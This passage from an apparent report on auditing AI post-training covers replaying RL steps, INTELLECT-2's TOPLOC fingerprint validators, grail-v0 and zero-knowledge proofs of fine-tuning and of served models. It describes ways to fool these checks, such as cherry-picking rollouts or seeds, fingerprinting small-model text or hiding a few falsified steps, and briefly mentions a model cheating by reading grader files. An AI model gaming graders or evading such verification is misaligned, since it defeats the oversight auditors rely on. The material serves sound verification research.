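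Few developers would let a second company repeat their training, but Verde's dispute procedure could still be useful in an audit. If the auditor reports a mismatch and the developer blames the auditor's equipment, a neutral referee could settle the dispute without rerunning the step. With 20 saved checkpoints, the parties repeat less than 6% of the training to locate the disagreement. Saving 100 reduces this to about 1%, but the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model then take up a few terabytes. Verde's exact arithmetic added 67% to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter model on an A100 chip and 126% to the LoRA fine-tuning time of an 8-billion-parameter model. It worked only on single chips.

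### Replaying reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues state that their method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the trainer cannot know the data in advance. The method can handle successive datasets, as long as each is large and complete before the model trains on it. Shavit likewise considers it "not obvious" how a developer could commit to data that the model has yet to write.

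*ReplayAudit* seals the record after training, so this is less of a problem. If the developer has logged the rollouts and rewards, an auditor can replay an update much like any other, but must also calculate the advantages. *ReplayAudit* tested only supervised fine-tuning, but the arithmetic is similar enough that this should work. Checkpoints are larger, though, if the developer trains all the weights instead of using LoRA. Saving Mellum 2's weights and optimizer state every five steps would have taken about 14 TB for its two reinforcement learning runs.

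An auditor who successfully replays the update learns very little about where the rollouts and rewards came from. A developer could write the answers by hand, make up the rewards, train the model on them and pass the audit. To verify that a model received particular reinforcement learning, the auditor also has to check that the stated version of the model generated the rollouts and that the stated grader scored them.

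An auditor can check rollouts by generating some of them again from the same weights, prompts and random seeds. Until recently this rarely gave the same text, because AI companies process many requests together in a batch, and the software chooses the fastest way to add numbers depending on what else is in the batch. This can change a token, and then the rest of the rollout can change too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the number of simultaneous requests changed a standard system's final answers on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

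*Detent* fixes the choices that depend on the batch. In tests on three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, all 512 rollouts per model came out identical when the researchers regenerated them in different batches. Generation was 8% to 16% slower than with the standard software. An earlier solution from the company Thinking Machines Lab caused a larger slowdown. Its basic version reduced speed by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), though the two figures come from different models and set-ups.

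Developers also have their own reason to want exact rollouts. Rollout and training software often compute slightly different token probabilities, as they did for Mellum 2. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes how this can distort learning, because the model in effect trains on the output of a slightly different model. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the average reward in a standard run fell from 0.73 to 0.44, while the run with exactly matching probabilities stayed stable and reached 0.84, though it took 18% more time per token. If large runs show similar results, developers may adopt exact rollouts anyway, which would give auditors one of the things they need with little extra effort.

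Replay still requires the auditor to have the same model, chips, software and settings as the developer, including the number of chips that share the model. Xin and colleagues tested mathematics problems with a single answer, but have not yet tested long tasks in which the model uses tools. In systems like the one for Mellum 2, the weights can also change in the middle of a rollout, so the log would have to record the token at which this happened.

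An auditor can also run the text of a stored rollout through the model once and compare each token's probability with the logged one, which is much faster than generating the text again. Some checks, such as TOPLOC, don't require exact arithmetic. But a rollout can pass these tests and still be unrepresentative. A developer could generate a hundred answers to a prompt and log only the sixteen it likes best. The model did write all sixteen, but training on them would push it in a direction that the stated procedure would not.

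Seeds alone don't solve this, because the developer could try many and keep the ones with convenient results. The approach of Choi and colleagues suggests using a fixed rule to compute each seed from a hash of the current checkpoint and the prompt, so that the developer couldn't choose the seeds. The record would also have to include any discarded rollouts, like those JetBrains dropped for Mellum 2, and the rule for discarding them.

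The auditor can check the rewards by rerunning the grader if it is a program that runs tests or compares numbers. If the grader is a language model, the auditor needs a saved copy of its weights and must reproduce its output exactly, as with the rollouts. Human ratings and scores from another company's online model cannot be reproduced this way, so the auditor can at most confirm that the developer used the logged scores.

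Tasks in which the model uses tools need a further check. *Auditability Is Not One Property* treats replay of the environment as separate from replay of the weight updates. To replay the environment, the auditor resets it with the same seed, repeats the model's actions and checks that the results match the record. This is easy in a closed simulation, but if the model searched the live internet, the auditor has to rely on the stored pages.

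Some developers already keep logs detailed enough for much of this. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes internal audits of a reinforcement learning run with 147 environments. Every one to three days, the developers examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, including the text and reward of every tool result. They looked mainly for cheating by the model, such as attempts to read the grader's files. They also rebuilt the work from the three best sessions in each environment to see what it actually did.

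Replay would not have found that kind of cheating. If a model gets full marks because it found the answer key, the grader will give it full marks again when the auditor reruns the grading. Someone still has to read the rollouts and decide whether the rewards make sense, as with the reward behind OpenAI's goblins.

An auditor can keep the work manageable by sampling rollouts as well as steps. If the developer changed the rewards of 41 of the 4,096 rollouts (1%) in one step of Mellum 2's training, an auditor who regraded 100 of that step's rollouts at random would find at least one changed reward about 64% of the time. If the developer did the same in every step, an auditor who checked 100 random rollouts in each of ten steps would almost certainly find a changed reward.

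### What the samples can miss

Suppose a developer has sealed 30,000 steps from all stages of a model's post-training, and an auditor replays 300 of them (1%), chosen at random. The table gives the chance that at least one of those 300 is bad.

| What the developer did | Chance that the auditor picks a bad step |
|---|---|
| Falsified 300 steps | 95% |
| Falsified 100 steps | 63% |
| Falsified 10 steps | 10% |
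| Falsified 1 step | 1% |
| Left a run out of the record | 0% |

Replay is therefore much better at exposing exaggeration than at finding small hidden changes. If a developer claims to have done 3,000 steps of safety training and did only half, it has to invent 1,500 steps, and the auditor will almost certainly pick some of them. But a few steps may be enough to undo part of a model's safety training. Mellum 2's Thinking run weakened the model's refusals in 100 steps, without anyone intending it. The auditor in this example would have to check about 7,800 steps, or 26% of the total, to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of ten bad steps.

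These odds also apply only if every stage gets the same share of the checks. An auditor who mainly cares about safety could replay all of a short safety stage and sample the other stages more lightly. That is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but the developer could then hide something more easily in the other stages, so the auditor shouldn't announce the plan before the developer seals the record.

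Sampling can't find a run that isn't in the record, but an auditor can catch some omissions by comparing hashes of the weights. The weights at the start of each stage should match those at the end of the previous one, and the last weights in the record should match those of the deployed model. These comparisons take very little compute and cover every stage. They would reveal an omitted stage in the direct sequence leading to the deployed model, unless the developer also falsified a step to connect the stages on either side. The auditor would then have to find that step by sampling, with the odds given in the table.

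The comparisons help less with other models that the developer trained along the way. If the final model learned from the outputs of a specialist, as DeepSeek-V4 did, the specialist's training is not part of that direct line. The developer can submit a flawless record of the distillation while leaving out something it taught the specialist. A record that begins with a finished base model has the same weakness, because that model may already have had undeclared post-training. *OPEN-1B* avoids this by starting from random weights. Most developers would be unwilling to open their first training run to an auditor to support a claim about the last stage, so auditors would have to look for missing runs in other ways, such as monitoring the data centre.

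## INTELLECT-2: checking rollouts made on untrusted machines

Replay checks a training record after the run has ended. The company Prime Intellect checked rollouts while its model INTELLECT-2 was still learning from them, because strangers' computers had generated them. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter model, released in May 2025, on mathematics and programming problems. Anyone with suitable chips could contribute, including people who might try to cheat. This is probably the best-documented case of someone verifying part of a large model's reinforcement learning as it happened.

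### Workers, validators and trainers

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes three roles. Workers download a recent version of the model, generate rollouts and upload them. Validators accept or reject each uploaded file. Trainers use the accepted rollouts to update the model with a variant of GRPO, then send the new weights to the workers. Prime Intellect trusted the validators and trainers but not the workers.

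Each step used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems, as in Mellum 2's training. Generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the model, so roughly four fifths of the computation ran on machines that Prime Intellect didn't control. Workers earned rewards for valid files, which gave them a reason to save money by using a smaller model or cutting answers short. If a validator rejected a file, the worker paid a penalty and was removed from the run.

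### How TOPLOC works

The validators relied mainly on a fingerprinting method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues introduced in *TOPLOC* (2025). As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, each list has 4,096 numbers. Activations depend on the model's weights and all the text so far, so a different model or prompt produces different activations.

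After every 32 new tokens, the worker picks out the 128 largest values in the last layer's list, because rounding differences between chips affect large values least. It then fits a polynomial with 128 coefficients through 128 points, each consisting of a position in the list and its value. The worker sends only these coefficients and one other number, 258 bytes in all, compared with about 262 KB for the complete lists for 32 tokens.

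The validator loads the same weights and runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model. It finds its own 128 largest values, evaluates the worker's polynomial at those positions, and compares the results with its own values. If the worker used another model, most of the positions will be different, and the polynomial will give more or less arbitrary values there.

Checking a rollout is faster than generating it. A model writing an answer has to finish each token before it can start the next, but a validator already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once. Jaghouar and colleagues write that this makes checking up to 100 times faster. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a later work on the same problem, puts the usual gain at three to five times. The lower figure is probably a better guide for a large company, which generates many answers in parallel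 and so already uses its chips more efficiently.

An honest worker's results differ slightly from the validator's, so the validator allows some mismatch. Computers store these numbers in scientific notation with powers of two, in which 6.5 is 1.625 × 2². The validator first compares the exponents and rejects the rollout if more than 38 of the 128 differ. Where the exponents match, it compares the remaining digits. The 16-bit format has 128 steps between one power of two and the next, so 6.5 and 6.53125 are one step apart. The validator accepts differences that average up to 10 steps and have a median of up to 8.

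Ong and colleagues tested the method on data-centre chips, gaming chips and several versions of the software. Honest runs produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Swapping the model for another produced at least 125 mismatches out of 128, and adding a short hidden instruction to always praise tacos produced at least 67. The method raised no false alarms and missed no substitutions. However, the researchers chose the limits after seeing the error statistics from these tests, so the results are weak evidence about error rates with new models or chips.

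Making the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1% in the INTELLECT-2 run. The validators checked random samples of the uploads and usually finished within a minute.

### Cheating that the fingerprints miss

A worker can have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over the finished text once to produce a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. Karvonen and colleagues call such fingerprints proof of "reconstructability" because they show that the right model processed the text but not that it wrote it.

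Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added a statistical test. A model usually gives fairly high probability to the tokens it chooses, but it gives near-zero probability to many tokens in text written by another model, so the validators looked for that pattern. They also checked that each answer either reached the maximum length or stopped at an end marker to which the model gave a probability of more than 0.1. This prevents workers from cutting answers short, though it presumably also rejects a few honestly generated answers that ended on an unlikely marker.

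Workers might also prefer easy problems. To prevent this, the system calculated a random seed for each file:

seed = worker's address × step + number of files already submitted in that step

The seed determined which problems a worker received, so validators could repeat the selection. This check did not stop a worker from generating extra answers to a problem and choosing which ones to upload, though workers had little reason to do the extra work.

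Small changes to the model are harder to detect than its replacement with a different model. Jaghouar and colleagues write that TOPLOC reliably detects versions with reduced numerical precision. Ong and colleagues are more cautious because their preliminary experiments found little difference between 8-bit and 16-bit versions. Karvonen and colleagues consider TOPLOC's fixed limits unsuitable for such cases.

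Ong and colleagues also expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and a step of reinforcement learning usually changes the weights very little. Their tests compared different models rather than successive checkpoints of one model. A passed TOPLOC check is therefore good evidence that some version of the stated model processed a rollout, but weaker evidence that this version was the exact checkpoint in the record.

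### Rollouts from older versions

Sending 62 GB of weights to the workers took 14 minutes on average. The trainers used rollouts from a version of the model at least two steps old instead of waiting. In earlier experiments with a much smaller model, delays of up to four steps had not slowed learning. The servers that passed on the weights kept only the last five versions, and the system usually rejected or discarded rollouts from outdated versions.

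The validators had to load the version of the model that the worker was supposed to have used, not the newest one. For an audit after the run, the developer would have to keep every version, about 6 TB for every 100 steps of a model this size. The trainers calculated the token probabilities needed for the update themselves because the values from the generation software were not reliable enough, and this also left workers with one fewer number they could falsify.

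### What nobody checked

Workers used their own machines to run the programs that graded code, and they reported the resulting rewards. Validators checked only that the rewards and advantages fell within set bounds. The total reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for each token by which the answer missed a target length. An answer that missed its target by 1,000 tokens should get 0.7 if it was correct and −0.3 if it was wrong. A worker could report 0.7 for the wrong answer and pass the check, because any bounds that allow honest rewards must include 0.7. Jaghouar and colleagues don't describe anyone regrading the answers.

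The INTELLECT-2 paper also describes no outside check on the trainers. Workers compared a hash of the weights they downloaded with one the trainers had published. This confirmed that the file had arrived intact, but the trainers could have published any weights they liked. The final model is public, but nobody verified that it came from the accepted rollouts. Replaying the updates could have checked this. The run also started from QwQ-32B, which another developer had already trained with extensive reinforcement learning, and TOPLOC does not check that earlier training.

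Even so, the checks are better evidence that the training took place than the finished model is. INTELLECT-2 scored 64.9% on a 2025 mathematics competition and 67.8% on a programming test, compared with 64.8% and 66.1% for QwQ-32B. From these scores alone, an outsider could hardly tell that two weeks of experiments with a worldwide network of computers separated the two models.

### grail-v0 and its cheats

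Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar system for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The system ran on Bittensor, a network that pays participants for computing work, with "miners" in place of INTELLECT-2's workers. The most important improvement is that validators recalculated the reward for each rollout they sampled and compared it with the miner's figure.

The fingerprint is also smaller. For each token checked, the miner takes the 32 largest activations, rounds them coarsely and combines them into a single 4-byte number, using random multipliers that both sides know. The validator accepts 201 of the 121,921 possible values, so a random guess has a 0.16% chance of passing. The chance of guessing correctly for all 16 tokens is about one in 10^44.

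Early in the deployment, some miners cheated by using the trick with the small model. Others altered the first few tokens of an answer to insert hints or the solution itself, which made the answers much shorter because the model no longer had to work the problem out. The fingerprints were valid in both cases. Templar Research responded by checking the probabilities of the chosen tokens, both across the whole answer and at its beginning. This check sometimes flags honest rollouts, so validators only ban a miner if a large share of its sampled rollouts fail.

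| Part of the training | INTELLECT-2 | grail-v0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that processed the text | Fingerprints | Fingerprints |
| Model that wrote the text | Statistical test | Statistical test |
| Choice of problems | Repeated from the seed | Compared with the assigned problem |
| Reward | Bounds only | Recalculated |
| Update of the weights | Trusted | Trusted |

grail-v0 worked in windows of about six minutes, and the trainer used new rollouts while the validators were still checking them. A cheat could therefore influence the model for one window before being caught. Templar Research found that this did not destabilise the training. It would be a bigger problem for an auditor, because a few bad rollouts could be enough to teach a model something specific, and banning the miner afterwards would not undo the update.

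Templar's developers later used the same fingerprint with 7-billion-parameter models. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) states that the fingerprint stops miners from submitting rollouts from outdated or modified checkpoints. If this holds for checkpoints only a step or two apart, it would improve on TOPLOC.

A network with many participants may not be independent of its organisers. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Covenant AI, the company behind grail, left Bittensor, and Covenant's founder called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". An accusation from one side doesn't prove who controls Bittensor, but an auditor who relied on such a network's validators would need to find out who controls it.

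### Checking how the model chose its words

In June 2025, Prime Intellect announced a second version of TOPLOC for a project in which volunteers generated training data. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes how workers and verifiers use the same random numbers to choose tokens, so a verifier can check the token choices as well as the activations. Volunteers contributed more than 1,250 chips within three days, according to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), and the project produced four million reasoning traces. The project involved no reinforcement learning, but the same check would work for rollouts.

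Karvonen and colleagues tested this idea in detail. Suppose a model gives two possible next tokens scores of 2.0 and 1.5. The software adds a random number to each, say 0.1 and 0.9, and picks the second token because its total is higher, at 2.4 against 2.1. A verifier with the same seed adds the same random numbers and will make the same choice unless the totals are so close that a rounding difference changes which is higher. If the worker reports the first token instead, the verifier records a gap of 0.3. A few small gaps are normal, but a high average over many tokens suggests that the worker didn't generate them as specified.

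With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched. In tests on three models, the method could distinguish a 4-bit compressed version from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The hardest case was a model that, like Mellum 2, sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The standard test could not reliably detect that a worker had set the randomness of the output 10% too high when the comparison data from honest runs came from several kinds of chips, but it could when both sides used the same hardware and software.

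These tests used answers of up to 512 tokens, while rollouts for reasoning models can run to tens of thousands. Longer texts give the verifier more evidence, but small numerical errors can also build up. Ong and colleagues saw a moderate increase in these errors over 2,048 tokens. If a developer makes generation exactly repeatable, as *Detent* does, the verifier can require identical tokens instead of allowing for numerical error.

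### The same checks inside one company

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion parameters, on a single cluster of 512 chips over two months, instead of using volunteers' machines. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), the paper describing this training, mentions neither TOPLOC nor validators, probably because the company no longer had strangers' work to check. Most commercial developers don't have any to check either.

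They do have reasons to check their own rollouts for errors. Senghaas and colleagues found that the mismatch between generation and training software can distort learning and even crash a run after several days. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends testing whether any method of speeding up generation has changed the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault that kept Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

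A company that runs such checks for its own benefit could keep the results for an auditor with little extra storage. TOPLOC needs about 8 bytes per token, so fingerprints for all of Mellum 2's rollouts would fit into about 400 GB even if every rollout had reached the maximum length. If checking a rollout takes a third to a fifth of the computation needed to generate it, an auditor who checked 1% of the rollouts would use only 0.2% to 0.3% of the computation needed to generate them all.

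The way developers organise training would also help. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a system in which rollouts pass through a central buffer on their way to the trainer, and reward requests go through a single gateway. A recorder at these two points would capture most of what INTELLECT-2's validators received, plus the rewards. But the company would control the recorder too, unless the auditor could secure it.

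The harder problem is that INTELLECT-2's checks protected an honest trainer from dishonest workers, whereas a regulator would mainly distrust the trainer. A developer could run the model over human-written refusals and produce perfect fingerprints. The statistical test might catch text that the model would be unlikely to write, but not genuine model answers that the developer had picked from a larger set.

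Shared random numbers make such selection much harder, as long as the developer can't choose them. The auditor could supply a seed for each step after the developer has committed to the checkpoint and the prompts, rather than relying on seeds computed from a hash of the checkpoint. If the record includes every answer that followed from the seed, the auditor can check a sample and grade it again, as grail-v0's validators do. This could provide strong evidence that a stated stage of reinforcement learning used genuine rollouts and the stated grader, but it would not support a claim that something was absent from the training.

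Fast training systems complicate the checks by changing the weights in the middle of a rollout. In INTELLECT-3's training, a single rollout could come from up to eight versions of the weights. Turning off these mid-rollout changes more than doubled the time per step, so developers are unlikely to do so for an auditor. Mellum 2's system makes checking simpler because it recalculates its stored activations for the earlier text after every change of weights. If the log records where each version started, the auditor can run the text through each version and compare only the tokens it generated.

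Prime Intellect paid for validators because bad rollouts would have damaged its own model, and workers accepted the checks because they wanted their rewards. A closed company has no similar reason to pay for a validator it doesn't control, so a regulator or an important customer would probably have to insist on one.

The auditor would also need the model's weights, since all these methods involve running the model. Karvonen and colleagues note that users can therefore check open models but not closed ones. A company could let the auditor run the checks on its premises without taking a copy of the weights. Cryptographic proofs could remove the auditor's need for access to the weights, but they would require far more computation.

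## Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning and of the served model

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer does the extra work that the auditor would have to do with replay or fingerprints. The auditor only has to check a fairly small file and never sees the weights or the training data. Researchers have built such proofs for fine-tuning with LoRA and for answers from a model with 400 billion parameters. No published system appears to prove a whole reinforcement learning run.

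### What a proof of fine-tuning states

Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights and the dataset, and declares the training program, including its settings and random seed. After training, it commits to the final weights. The proof shows that the developer has weights and data that match these commitments and satisfy two equations at every step t:

batch(t) = select(dataset, seed, t)

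weights(t+1) = update(weights(t), batch(t))

For a run of 1,000 steps, the proof covers all 1,000 updates. An undeclared batch or a changed learning rate at a single step would produce different final weights, for which the developer would have no valid proof. Replaying a sample of steps takes less compute but can miss undeclared changes that affect only a few steps.

A complete proof therefore also shows that nothing except the declared data and program changed the weights between the two commitments. But the starting weights may already have had undeclared training. A developer could also run the program with many different seeds and prove only the run it liked best, unless someone else supplies the seed.

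*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for LoRA. The starting model, the training program and the commitment to the dataset are public, while the training examples stay private. The developer can either reveal which examples went into each batch, so that others can repeat the selection, or keep this private too. The commitment also covers a manifest of the data's sources, licences and preprocessing. Counters enforce quotas during each pass through the data, so a developer could prove, for example, that no more than 10% of the examples in a pass came from a particular source.

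A similar counter could presumably enforce a minimum share of safety examples, but the proof relies on the labels in the manifest. A developer could meet the quota with cooking recipes labeled "safety", and the proof would still be valid. Someone the developer trusts would still have to read at least a random sample of the data to check the labels.

### How the checker avoids repeating the work

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the system now called VeriLoRA, explains how a checker can confirm such a multiplication without redoing it. The method turns the claimed result into an equation between polynomials. The checker then picks random points, and the developer must show that the two sides of the equation agree there.

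This works because two different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. If they have degree d and each variable can take |F| values, the chance that they agree is at most d/|F|. With a degree of 2 and about 2^61 possible values, a false claim would pass one such check less than once in 10^18 attempts. Functions such as exponentials are hard to express as polynomials, so the developer proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a public table.

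VeriLoRA proves all three parts of a LoRA training step: running the model on the examples, calculating the gradients, and updating the small added matrices. It keeps both the model's weights and the data private, whereas *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* starts from a public model. Liao and colleagues tested VeriLoRA on models with up to 13 billion parameters. At that size, proving one step on one small batch takes about 250 seconds on an A100 chip, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). Proving 1,000 such steps would take about 69 hours.

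Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step with texts of 2,048 tokens, or five to nine hours for 1,000 steps. The set-ups differ, so this doesn't show that their method is ten times faster. Their system also combines the proofs of all the steps into one file of 4 to 6 MB, which anyone can check in less than 0.2 seconds.

Both systems benefit because LoRA changes only a small number of weights. Large developers often train all the weights, which requires a gradient for each one. Kaizen, an earlier system that proves full training, needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and concludes that proving every gradient calculation of a large language model is impractical with current techniques.

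### The problem with rounding

Rounding complicates proofs as well as replay. AI chips calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Proof systems use whole numbers in a finite field, where counting starts again from zero at a large prime. Addition in the field is exact, and the order of the additions doesn't change the result. Each multiplication takes one simple equation. Reproducing a chip's floating-point addition takes more equations to align the digits and round the result, and the proof must add the numbers in the same order as the chip did. A training run contains an enormous number of these additions.

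Most systems avoid the problem by converting the model to fixed-point numbers, for instance by storing 0.137 as 137 with an agreed scale of 1,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for proving a model's answers but not for proving training, because the proof then describes a different calculation from the one the chips performed. Tiny differences at each training step can also add up to noticeably different weights.

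A developer could get around this by releasing the weights that the fixed-point calculation produces. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, fixed-point arithmetic and other approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. A company might accept that for a short safety stage, but it would be much less likely to do so for the long reinforcement learning run that gives a model its coding skills.

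### Proving a score instead of the training

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, proves how a finished checkpoint scores on texts that the auditor chooses. It doesn't prove anything about how the checkpoint was trained, although the paper's title calls it a "proof of training". The auditor first decides what to measure, then reveals the texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't train the model to do well on them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves the score without revealing the weights.

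The computation required doesn't depend on how long the training took. For texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times cover the model's main operations, measured separately, so a complete proof might take longer.

An auditor could use this to measure the probability a model assigns to a set of refusals, or to compare a checkpoint with an earlier one. Suppose a developer commits to the checkpoints before and after its safety stage. The auditor writes new harmful requests with suitable refusals, and the developer proves that the later checkpoint assigns the refusals a higher probability. That would be decent evidence that something done between the two checkpoints made the model more likely to refuse. It wouldn't show whether the developer used reinforcement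 learning, trained the model on example answers or merged it with another model.

Later training can weaken the model's refusals, as it did for Mellum 2, so the auditor should insist on the final checkpoint and on evidence that customers are served it.

### FlashProve and the identity claim

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge checks of language models' answers as thousands of times slower than running the models. The overhead has fallen a lot since then. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. With FlashProve, a model's provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, then attaches to each answer a proof that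 those weights produced it.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. The commitment took about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, a single H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens per second when it handled 24 requests together, but only 17 when it handled one, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens.

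A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 MB. The user can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without a copy of the weights.

Anthropic says proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the figures behind this range: about 72 times across the test runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline was vLLM, a popular program for serving models, running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s, while FlashProve proved a 4-bit version on one H100.

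The multiple depends a lot on this choice of baseline. Proving ran at 110 tokens per second, so a factor of 72 to 94 implies that vLLM processed around 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per second on each chip. If a company used its chips less efficiently and processed, say, 2,000 tokens per second on each, proving would take only 18 times as long as serving, even though the proving speed would be the same. The proving speed is therefore more useful than the multiple for planning an audit.

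A provider wouldn't need to prove every answer. FlashProve creates its proofs after the model has answered, so users or auditors could ask for proofs of randomly chosen answers they have already received. Proving one request in 1,000 would add less than 10% to the GPU time of normal serving. If the provider secretly sent 1% of requests to a cheaper model, an auditor who demanded proofs for 300 random answers would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that the provider couldn't prove. The provider would have to store whatever it needs for the proofs and treat the auditor's requests like everyone else's until the auditor asked for proofs.

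FlashProve isn't ready for such use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and a reasoning model may write many times that before it answers. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". Its researchers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove the main security properties of the protocol. But Pogorelec notes that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

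Even so, this is probably the most practical near-term use of zero-knowledge proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting organised by the research group FAR.AI, singles out proofs of which model version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. They would let users check whether outside evaluators tested the version they are using. Developers also have a reason to want such proofs, because they could reveal that an insider or intruder had tampered with a model.

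### From the served weights back to the training

A FlashProve proof shows that an answer came from a particular set of weights, but not how those weights were trained. If a developer skipped safety training, committed to the resulting weights and served them to everyone, every proof would still be valid. The proofs are evidence about training only if the weights behind the public commitment match the final weights in a training record or a proof of fine-tuning.

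The served weights may not match the trained ones directly, because developers often train a model in one number format and serve it in a more compact one. They would then have to show that the served weights are a rounded copy of the trained ones. Anyone who has both sets can check this easily, and proving it should take little computation compared with proving the training. Different proof systems also commit to weights in different ways, so the developer would have to prove that two commitments refer to the same weights.

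Two products can also have the same weights but different safeguards, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do, so a proof about a product's safety would have to cover any filters around the model and the developer's hidden instructions to it.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Since the developer can't commit to rollouts before the model has written them, a proof of reinforcement learning would have to treat them as intermediate results, like the weights halfway through a run. At each step it would have to show that

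rollouts = generate(weights(t), prompts, seed)

rewards = grade(prompts, rollouts)

weights(t+1) = update(weights(t), keep(rollouts, rewards))

where "keep" is the rule for dropping rollouts. The developer would commit in advance only to the starting weights, the prompts, the grader and the rules, and the auditor could supply the seed. The proof would then rule out handwritten answers, invented rewards and a convenient selection of rollouts.

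Most of the work in proving reinforcement learning would be in proving how the rollouts were generated and graded. Liang and colleagues write that GRPO and similar methods only replace one loss function with another and leave the model's structure unchanged, which is true of the update but doesn't address the rollouts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the problems their design doesn't yet cover.

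The published costs allow a rough estimate for one step with 4,096 rollouts, as in Mellum 2's training. The table assumes that each rollout has 10,000 tokens, that the developer generates 1.5 times as many rollouts as it uses, and that the grader is a language model that takes about as much compute to run as the one being trained.

| Part of the step | Basis of the estimate | Proving time on one chip |
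|---|---|---|
| Committing to the new weights | 39 minutes per checkpoint with FlashProve | 0.7 hours |
| Generating 6,144 rollouts | 110 tokens per second with FlashProve | 155 hours |
| Grading them | The same rate | 155 hours |
| Dropping rollouts and calculating advantages | A few sums per prompt | Very little |
| Updating the weights | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per 2,048 tokens with *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* | 93 to 173 hours |

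The total is 400 to 480 hours per step, so a run of 100 steps would occupy 128 chips for about two weeks. The actual total could easily be several times higher, since FlashProve hasn't handled texts this long, the figure for the update applies only to LoRA, and the two systems use different arithmetic. But a simple program usually takes much less computation to prove than a language model, so automatic grading by such a program could save much of the 155 hours in the third row.

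A large developer could do this for a short safety stage, but probably not for its main reinforcement learning run. It could also prove only a random 1% of the rollouts and their grades, which would reduce those two rows from 310 hours to about three. The auditor would then have only the same chance of detecting a problem as in a spot check, but would still not need to see the weights. If the developer lets the auditor see them, replay takes far less compute.

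Some graders and environments can't be part of such a proof. A proof can't show that a human rater judged an answer fairly. If the model used the internet, the developer could use an oracle, a tool that can prove a page came from a particular website. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that an oracle can't establish that the information on the page is correct.

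Mistakes in the training program are also a problem, because the proof shows only that the developer ran the program it had committed to. When a technical error exposed chains of thought to Anthropic's reward code, the training software ran as written, so a proof of that run would have been valid. To support the claim that no reward depended on the chain of thought, the proof would need an additional condition, such as that the grader's input contains only the text after the reasoning. The auditor would have to think of that condition and check that the program expresses it correctly.

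### A plan for proofs of frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think zero-knowledge proofs can be made less expensive. They quote an earlier estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000, and propose a design that they expect to slow training by only 2% to 10%. That would add $2 million to $10 million to a $100 million run, excluding the cost of producing the proofs.

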